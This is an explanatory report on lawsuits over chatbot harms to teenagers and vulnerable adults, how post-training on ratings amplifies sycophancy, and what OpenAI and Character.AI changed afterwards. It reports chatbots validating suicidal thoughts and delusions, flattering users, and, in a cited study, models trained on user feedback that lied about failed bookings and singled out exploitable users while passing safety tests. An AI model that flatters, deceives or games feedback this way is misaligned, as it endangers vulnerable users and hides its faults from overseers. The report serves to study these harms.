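# Chatbot harms to minors and vulnerable users, and scrutiny of how AI models are trained and tested

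## The cases, and the difference between fixing a product and examining its training

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI, are mainly for conversation, friendship, romance or role-play. Assistant chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are general-purpose tools for tasks like homework, writing or programming, though some people also turn to them for emotional support. Since October 2024, families and users have sued makers of both kinds, alleging that the chatbots contributed to suicides, delusions and other harm. State attorneys general have since sued too. Eight announced suits against OpenAI on a single day in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), and California's attorney general sued the company in November (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*,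 2026).

A company under this kind of pressure can respond cheaply by adding an age check to an otherwise unchanged chatbot. It can also take the more expensive steps of retraining the underlying model or testing the next one for longer before release. Anyone with an account can see the age check, but outsiders learn about the training and testing only if the company chooses to disclose them or is compelled to.

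### Two deaths

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) recounts the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, as his mother alleged it. At that stage of a lawsuit, the judge has to take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. Sewell installed Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages twelve and up. Its users talk to "Characters", chatbots that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals. Sewell talked mostly to ones modelled on figures from *Game of Thrones*, and the exchanges became romantic and sexual. He grew withdrawn and quit a school basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and attributed his troubles to social media. His parents took away his phone in late February 2024. Five days later he found it, wrote to the chatbot again, and died by suicide.

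His mother, Megan Garcia, sued on 22 October 2024, with claims that included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices (Garcia, 2024). She named as defendants Character Technologies (the company behind the app), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Google was included because the founders had worked there on an earlier conversational model, LaMDA. By Garcia's account, they wanted to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and launched Character.AI, and in August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired them both. If that history is right, people at a large developer had weighed the risks of a closely related model years before Sewell installed the app, so the case concerns much more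 than the app's age rating.

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the claims and that Character.AI is not legally a product. The judge let part of the case go ahead in May 2025, and the companies later agreed to settle, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. Over the following months he told it about his anxiety and then his suicidal thoughts, and he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In *Complaint*, Raine and Raine (2025) allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information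 about methods and drew him away from his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline without stopping it. Those systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content, according to Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*.

OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing. In a blog post the same day, it said that it trains ChatGPT to direct people in distress to crisis lines, but that this protection can weaken as a conversation grows long. It said it would strengthen safeguards for long conversations. It also said that its newer model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, meaning that it was less prone to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests.

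The Raine case was brought against OpenAI, whereas earlier cases had been against Character.AI, which ran a role-play app. OpenAI is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Adam had started using ChatGPT for help with geometry and chemistry.

### From one suit to thirty-three

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had represented Garcia, filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California state courts. They acted for six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). The three survivors, aged 30 to 48, say ChatGPT drew them into delusions. All seven suits, like the Raines', concern GPT-4o, and the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released it early despite internal warnings about its sycophancy.

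Eight days later the lawyers asked for a coordinated proceeding, a California procedure that places similar lawsuits before one judge. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, and named twelve cases: the Raines', the seven from November and four newer ones. He left out a thirteenth because he saw no sign that its lawyers had given proper notice, which may be why press counts differ. The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. By August it had a permanent judge, Ethan Schulman, who approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, is now a defendant too. The number of cases had reached 33 by 1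 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

The later suits, some inside the proceeding and some outside it, involve more than lonely teenagers talking to chatbots. In some of them, the person who died never used the chatbot. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself, Fortune (2025) reported in December. A federal suit over the same deaths is running alongside the state case. OpenAI wanted the federal suit to give way, but Judge Seeborg refused, partly because what a company knew about the risk of self-harm may differ from what it knew about the risk of harm to others, the Daily Journal reported. In April 2026, families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven federal suits over a school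 shooting there. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for gun violence but failed to tell the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026).

Other plaintiffs complain of bad advice. The parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose allege that ChatGPT coached him in drug use (Daily Journal, *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*, 2026). A Florida pastor says its medical advice made him delay treatment for a blood clot in the lung (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Suits over suicide and delusion have also continued. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, announced a case over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, and two cases by users who say ChatGPT brought on psychosis and who are now recovering.

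Thirty-three suits are a poor guide to how often chatbots hurt people, because lawyers choose which cases to bring and OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. The mix of plaintiffs is more informative. Six of the eight people in the first group of OpenAI cases were adults, and an age check does not protect a 48-year-old man. It is not clear that a better warning on her son's screen would have protected Suzanne Adams either. As more of the suits involve adults, it becomes harder to address them all with remedies designed for children.

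### The layers of a chatbot

A chatbot is made of several parts, though users experience it as one voice. A company can change some of these parts in an afternoon, but changing others takes months.

Training starts with pretraining. The developer runs a huge amount of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The resulting model can continue almost any text, a cruel message as readily as a kind one.

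Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. People write example answers for it to imitate, and people or other AI systems rate competing answers. The developer usually uses those ratings to build a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Further training then adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this stage, including its warmth and how readily it refuses or agrees. If raters prefer flattering answers, those answers will score higher, so training can teach the chatbot to flatter without anyone writing an instruction to do so.

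This makes a chatbot an odd fit for a legal inquiry into who designed what. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the rival developer Anthropic, contrasting chatbots with video games, in which a character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. A chatbot's reply isn't written into its code. To find out why a model tends to answer a despairing teenager in a certain way, an investigator would have to examine the training data and the ratings, and even those might not explain it.

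Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and the Raines argue that its rules were meant to prevent the harm their son suffered. Such a document guides the people and systems that produce training examples and ratings. Rewriting it has no effect on a trained model until the company trains the model on the new version or includes the text in the model's input.

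The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before each conversation, normally out of the user's sight. Staff can rewrite it in minutes without changing the trained model's weights. Character.AI users do something similar when they create a custom Character by typing in a name, a description and a definition. Garcia alleged that such Characters still depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data. Her allegation matters because a company could otherwise argue that the user had made the Character.

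Filters are separate programs that scan messages and can block a reply, redirect the user or alert a human reviewer. The Raines allege that OpenAI used them to refuse requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use them to stop conversations about self-harm.

The last layer is the app itself, which includes accounts, an age gate, parental controls, time limits, and a memory that carries personal details from one conversation into the next. The table sorts some possible responses by the layer they affect.

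| Layer | Example of a response | Level |
|---|---|---|
| App | Check ages, add parental controls, limit sessions, switch off memory for minors | Product |
| Filter | Stop or redirect conversations about self-harm, alert a reviewer | Product |
| System prompt | Instruct the model to suggest a crisis line | Product |
| Specification | Write new rules on emotional dependence | Training, once the company trains on them |
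| Post-training | Change the raters' guidance or the reward model, then retrain | Training |
| Pretraining | Leave certain data out of the next model | Training |
| The whole stack, before release | Simulate long conversations with users in crisis, delay the launch if the results are bad | Testing |

### Three levels of scrutiny

Product-level scrutiny covers what surrounds the model, such as whether the app checked ages and whether a filter caught the dangerous messages. A product fix changes these parts and leaves the model as trained. Scrutiny of training covers the data, the ratings, the reward model, and who decided what to reward. Scrutiny of pre-deployment testing covers what the developer tested before releasing the model, what it found, and whether anyone who saw bad results could have stopped or delayed the release.

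A company can change its training without any scrutiny. OpenAI said its new model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic, which would be a change to the model itself. No court had ordered that change, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the Raines sued. A court can also make a company hand over its test results without requiring it to change the model.

The Raines' allegations cover ChatGPT's features, the design of the model behind it, and the testing before its launch. They object to ChatGPT's memory and its failure to cut off dangerous conversations. They say OpenAI built GPT-4o to mirror and affirm its users' emotions. They also allege that Altman bypassed safety protocols to speed up the model's launch in May 2024, leaving too little time for testing. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Arshad that the case would examine whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market.

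The families' requests are narrower. The Raines want damages and an injunction, a court order that would require safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. The November plaintiffs asked for damages and, mostly, for product fixes such as stricter safeguards in discussions of self-harm, according to TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis*. A family could therefore win everything it asked for without a judge ordering OpenAI to train or test its models differently. But to prove an allegation that testing was rushed, the family would need evidence about the testing.

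### How a lawsuit gets to the evidence

A US civil case opens with a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts, the legal claims and the relief the plaintiff wants. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it, arguing that the law offers no remedy even if every alleged fact is true. Claims that survive go on to discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Judges often let a company keep sensitive material confidential, so the other side's lawyers may read papers that the public never sees. After discovery, either side can ask the judge to decide the case without a trial, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to resolve. If the judge doesn't, the case goes to trial. The parties can settle at any point, and most do, which normally ends the search for evidence. When cases are coordinated, one judge can manage these steps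 for all of them. In the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court order, the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that preparing the first eight cases would require retrieving terabytes of records and questioning at least 20 company personnel, along with 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

A lawsuit over a missing safeguard can, in principle, end with engineers explaining under oath how they built a reward model, or much earlier with a payment and a new parental control. Regulators can also investigate, and legislators can require tests that no plaintiff asked for. In all three settings, it is unclear under what conditions scrutiny of a product will extend to how the model was trained and how it was tested before release.

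## How training can make a chatbot harmful to vulnerable users

Post-training can turn raters' slight preference for validation into a strong habit in the chatbot, as a simple calculation with two answers shows.

### From ratings to behaviour

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his friends have all turned against him and that he is cutting them off. The model writes two replies. Answer A asks whether he might have misread them. Answer B says he is right to feel betrayed and deserves better friends. An expert would give A 0.8 out of 1 for quality and B 0.6. The man, if someone asked him on the spot how much he liked each reply, would give A 0.4 and B 0.9. (These are made-up numbers, chosen to keep the sums easy.)

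A rater now compares the two answers and picks one. Raters are supposed to judge quality, but approval leaks in, especially when the rater is also the user. If approval carries a weight of w and quality carries the rest, the overall scores are:

A: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

B: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

B scores higher than A when 0.7w is greater than 0.2, or w is above 2/7 (about 0.29). So a rater can care more than twice as much about quality as about approval and still prefer the worse answer.

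Real raters are inconsistent, so the next step treats their choices as probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, assumes that the chance of B beating A depends only on the gap between their scores. It equals σ(r_B − r_A), where r is an answer's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The developer trains the reward model to produce scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible, by minimising this loss:

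Loss = −average of log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

Here x is the user's message, and the average runs over all the comparisons. The loss is large when the reward model scores a rejected answer well above the chosen one. The reward model learns which answers are chosen, but the formula has no term for whether an answer was true or helped the user.

If w is 0.5, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.75. Since σ(0.15) is about 0.54, raters pick B about 54% of the time. A reward model trained on enough of these comparisons will score B about 0.15 above A.

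Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Under the usual form of that penalty, the ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and a smaller β means a weaker penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the starting model gave A and B equally often and β is 0.05, the odds of B over A become e^3, or about 20 to 1. The chatbot then gives B, the validating answer, about 95% of the time, although raters preferred it only 54% of the time.

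Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the general case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. To a first approximation, training increases sycophancy when answers that endorse the user's stated belief earn a higher average reward than answers that don't. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops the increase, a penalty on the reward for agreeing. In the example, the penalty would take 0.15 off B's score and return the chatbot to even odds. Using such a penalty in practice requires distinguishing unwarranted agreement from warranted agreement, because the chatbot should still tell users when they are right.

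### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in a product that OpenAI said had 500 million weekly users. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff could see the problem by 27 April and rewrote the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the effect. The next day they began restoring an earlier version of the model.

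OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including correctness, safety, fit with its Model Spec and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including changes to memory, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the worked example, this is like raising w from 0.2, where the challenging answer leads by 0.06, to 0.3, where the validating answer is just ahead.

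When OpenAI tested the update, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial release seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm done by malicious users, though staff also checked answers on suicide and health. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

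The trial release was a poor check on this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which were close to what the new training signal had rewarded, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on it. OpenAI conceded in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

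This is a company's account of its own mistake, written within days, and it includes no figures for the weights or the test results. It also doesn't fully explain the lawsuits. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update came out, so it can't have played a part in his death, and the plaintiffs' complaints concern GPT-4o more broadly. According to the account, staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

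### Training on users' approval

Five months before the update, researchers had trained models on simulated user feedback and produced behavior much worse than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on the results with KTO, a method that learns from single ratings rather than paired comparisons, then collected fresh conversations with the new model and repeated the process.

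The researchers used about 128,000 opening prompts in four kinds of conversation. In therapy-like conversations, users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or violence, and the model learned to give it. In another setting, a flight or ticket booking failed but the user couldn't see the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. It also learned to play down the dangers of risky choices and to agree with extreme political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

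All of that assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. So Williams and colleagues ran the therapy conversations again with only some "gameable" users, people who would approve of harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice, because treating the two groups differently scores best. The model can learn to do this from user feedback because the feedback comes from the same person whose messages it has just read. With paid raters, it usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average.

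The obvious remedies had limited success. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, though it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

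The study shows that a model can treat 98% of users well, pass the usual tests, and still be dangerous to the rest. This matters when the plaintiffs are a tiny and unusual fraction of a product's users. But the study gives no evidence that a commercial chatbot targets vulnerable people in this way. The users were simulated, the conversations lasted one or two turns, and the researchers call the risky-choices setting unrealistic. The models were small, although the basic effect also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

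### Do people really reward flattery?

Later studies used real users instead of simulated ones. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of cases where members of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

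In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people who got a sycophantic reply became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and about 10% less willing to repair things, than those who used the non-sycophantic model. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made no significant difference to its influence, which suggests that reminding users a chatbot isn't human may do little to protect them.

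In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

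Users do tend to prefer flattery, but it is less clear whether that preference explains why models flatter them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Meta graded about 42,000 examples from three collections of human ratings. For each collection, they took the share of cases where the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival and subtracted the share where it was less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in a collection built to represent people from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was the correct answer.

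That counts against the idea that raters simply like being told they're right. But a gap of 8 or 10 points isn't reassuring, because the raters in the worked example preferred B by a similar margin, 54 to 46, and the optimisation step amplified that preference. The averages also hide some worse results. Where users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, though it was slightly negative in the five-country collection. The results seem to depend heavily on who the raters are and what the developer asks them. The Meta study examined the ratings without training a model on them, so it doesn't show how much sycophancy they would produce.

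Developers who use AI models as raters can give them a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model this way, using 20 admirable-sounding values that seemed likely to cause trouble. They asked another AI to write rubrics for these values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony included an instruction to reward responses that avoid correcting a user's factual errors. Models trained on such rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics for the opposite values. The effect was modest even though the values were chosen to produce one, and among 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Still, the difference for the hand-picked values grew steadily during training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to almost 3 after 1,000.

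The biggest effect in the study came from information about the user, not from raters. When the researchers gave 14 existing models a paragraph describing the user, much as a chatbot's memory feature might, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average. A company could reduce that by switching memory off. But the same paragraph raised the rate by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, so the harm a memory feature does depends heavily on the model.

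### Long conversations and delusions

After the Raines sued, OpenAI said that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The model's weights don't change during a conversation, but its input grows, because each reply continues a text containing everything both sides have said so far. If that text is two hundred messages of mutual agreement, more agreement is a natural way to continue it. Ratings may not help much here, since developers typically collect them on single interactions (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*).

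In tests with several turns, chatbots' responses do get worse, sometimes quickly. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) reports that in health conversations, a model can eventually abandon its first answer and endorse a wrong self-diagnosis if the user keeps raising alternative explanations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply met the study's requirements and a later one broke one of them. The researchers selected conversations for that pattern, so the sample shows that it happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

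These exchanges are still very short compared with the months of conversation in the lawsuits. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) argues that in mental health, harm may occur without a breach. Current models are fairly good at catching an openly dangerous message, but a user can become dependent through a long series of comforting replies that are each acceptable.

The length of a conversation may not by itself make a chatbot more likely to agree inappropriately. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a long, unrelated conversation about maths, science and coding before the user's message, inappropriate agreement fell by about 1.5 points. When the earlier conversation was personal, inappropriate agreement rose by roughly 2 points, even if that conversation came from a different person. Limiting the number of messages would therefore be a rather imprecise fix.

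*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of real cases. The researchers obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, 391,562 messages in all, and used an AI model to label them for 28 kinds of behaviour. They checked a sample by hand and agreed with the labels 78% of the time. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, and about one in five implied that the chatbot was sentient. The chatbots often restated what the user had said, called it unique and described it as enormously important.

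The team read every message that the AI model had labelled as suicidal and confirmed that 69 were. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. When users talked about violence against others, the chatbot discouraged them only about one time in six.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they otherwise did. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to turn romantic. The sample can't be used to tell which, because many participants came from a support group, the team left out logs with no sign of delusion, and there was no comparison group of people who had used chatbots just as heavily without harm. The 19 logs show what happened in some very bad cases, but not how common such cases are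 or whether the person would have become delusional anyway.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether sycophancy causes delusional spiraling. The simulated user reasons perfectly, updating beliefs by the rules of probability. Increasing the chatbot's sycophancy while holding everything else fixed makes this user more likely to spiral into a false belief. Forcing the chatbot to state only true facts reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the chatbot can still pick facts that support what the user already suspects. If people behave anything like the simulated user, better fact-checking won't be enough. TheModel doesn't show how large the effect is in people, who aren't perfect reasoners and can also talk to their families.

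### What studies of users show about cause

People may turn to chatbots because they are lonely or unwell, so a survey that finds heavy users are worse off can't establish whether the chatbot made them so. Random assignment solves this problem, but only for the factors that researchers assign.

The best-known trial, by MIT and OpenAI researchers, shows how easily people can misread such a study. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but socialised slightly less. Those who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier,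 more dependent on it and less sociable.

Because of the second finding, the trial is often cited as evidence that chatbots cause loneliness. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot each day, so this finding is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't rule out, for example, a break-up in week two that made someone both lonelier and keener to use the chatbot. The average fall in loneliness doesn't show a benefit either, because every group used a chatbot and the season could have caused the change. The trial can support comparisons between its assigned groups, but the differences were small and mixed. People assigned personal conversations ended up a little lonelier than those assigned free conversation, but less dependent on the chatbot.

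Kirk and colleagues, at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran a randomised trial of chatbot behaviour closer to that at issue in the lawsuits. They made versions of one model more or less relationship-seeking by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity. Then 2,028 British adults talked to their assigned version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Attachment, however, grew. People using the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but their emotional and social health did not measurably improve.

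Since participants didn't choose their version, this is good evidence that a model's manner causes attachment. It also shows a flaw in training on quick ratings, which would have favoured the versions that people later tired of. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one, one more person developed a pattern of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. This pattern isn't a clinical diagnosis, and the relationship-seeking versions didn't measurably worsen people's mental health.

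Ibrahim and colleagues found something broadly similar in the three-week part of their work, which had 1,364 participants. People assigned a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than people assigned a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

None of this shows what would happen if people stopped using chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and saw more people in person. Its mood and general wellbeing didn't change. A fifth of participants dropped out, more of them from the one-day group, and everyone knew which group they were in.

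Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and practical questions, and only about 3% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that when they didn't have it, they asked a relative or colleague. If that explains the result, the cause was convenience, and a less flattering model or a better crisis filter would not remove it.

The longest follow-up of companion chatbot users is an observational study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily engaged reported slightly lower wellbeing, and spending less time with people in person accounted for most of the link. The study adjusted for earlier wellbeing, but it measured later chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same survey, so people whose social lives had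 shrunk for other reasons may have talked to Character.AI more as a result. Nearly two-thirds of the original group were also missing from the second survey.

Some evidence, including from experiments, also shows benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews studies in which companion chatbots temporarily relieved loneliness, in one case about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned student peer worked better than texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. Moore and colleagues, whose own data are grim, cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. A purpose-built therapy tool differs from Character.AI, but results like these make it hard to argue that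 emotional conversation with a chatbot is harmful in itself, and they are a reason to examine how a particular model behaves.

The trials provide the least evidence about the outcomes that led to the lawsuits. They measured things like loneliness, mood and attachment, mostly in ordinary adults. If a chatbot caused psychosis in one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 participants would probably not include a case, but there would be 70,000 cases among the 700 million weekly users that OpenAI claimed. No ethics board would let researchers assign suicidal teenagers to a sycophantic model. Evidence about rare and severe harm will have to come mainly from the records of people who were already using these products, most of which the companies hold. Moore and colleagues, who had to find their 19 participants through a survey and a support group, want developers to share anonymised reports of harm,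 including borderline cases, with independent researchers and public health authorities.

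## What the companies changed, in the product and in the model

Character.AI made the bluntest change by banning under-18s from open-ended chat with its Characters. It announced the ban in October 2025, as lawsuits mounted, and the ban took effect the next month. The company also introduced an age-verification system, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). Lawyers for the families questioned how the ban would work in practice and worried about children who had grown dependent on the chatbots and would suddenly lose them. A company can impose such a ban without retraining its models, and adults can still talk to the same Characters.

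OpenAI kept its teenage users and added controls. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a week after the Raines sued, it promised parental controls within a month. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set quiet hours and switch off features such as voice mode and memory, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent gets a notice. Linked parents can also get alerts about dangerous conversations. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would start estimating users' ages from information such as when they are active and what they discuss. Since August, users who give an age between 13 and 17, or whom the system classifies as minors, are automatically placed in a teen version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

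OpenAI also began routing sensitive conversations to different models, which is harder to classify as a product change or a model change. Routing doesn't change any model's weights, but it only helps if the second model gives better answers than the first. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system works message by message. When a conversation turns emotional, the system may switch temporarily to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether.

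Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, worked with Stanford researchers to test ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. It noted that the chatbots had recently improved at handling explicit messages about suicide and self-harm, though all four still failed to recognise other mental health conditions consistently. Testing a chatbot's answers can't show whether the company retrained the model or added a filter. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those involving AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

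| Date | Company | Measure | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls | App |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Routing of sensitive messages | Choice of model |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Clearer rules on delusions and real-world relationships | Specification |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Retraining of the default model to respond to distress | Post-training |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | New standard tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies | Testing |
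| By November 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Better answers to explicit messages about suicide | Unclear from outside |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | End of open-ended chat for under-18s, with age checks | App |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction | App |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Withdrawal of GPT-4o | Choice of model |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Summaries that carry warning signs from one conversation to another | Model's input |
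| August 2026 | OpenAI | Extra teen-safety training, first published under-18 tests | Post-training, testing |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens | App, system prompt, filters |
| August 2026 | Meta | Court-ordered overhaul of teen safeguards | App |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Under-18 rules in the post-training of GPT-6 Astra | Post-training |

Some product changes loosened limits on use. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the limit on free users' text chats, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). The limit restrained heavy use, although it wasn't a safety measure.

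### Retraining the default model

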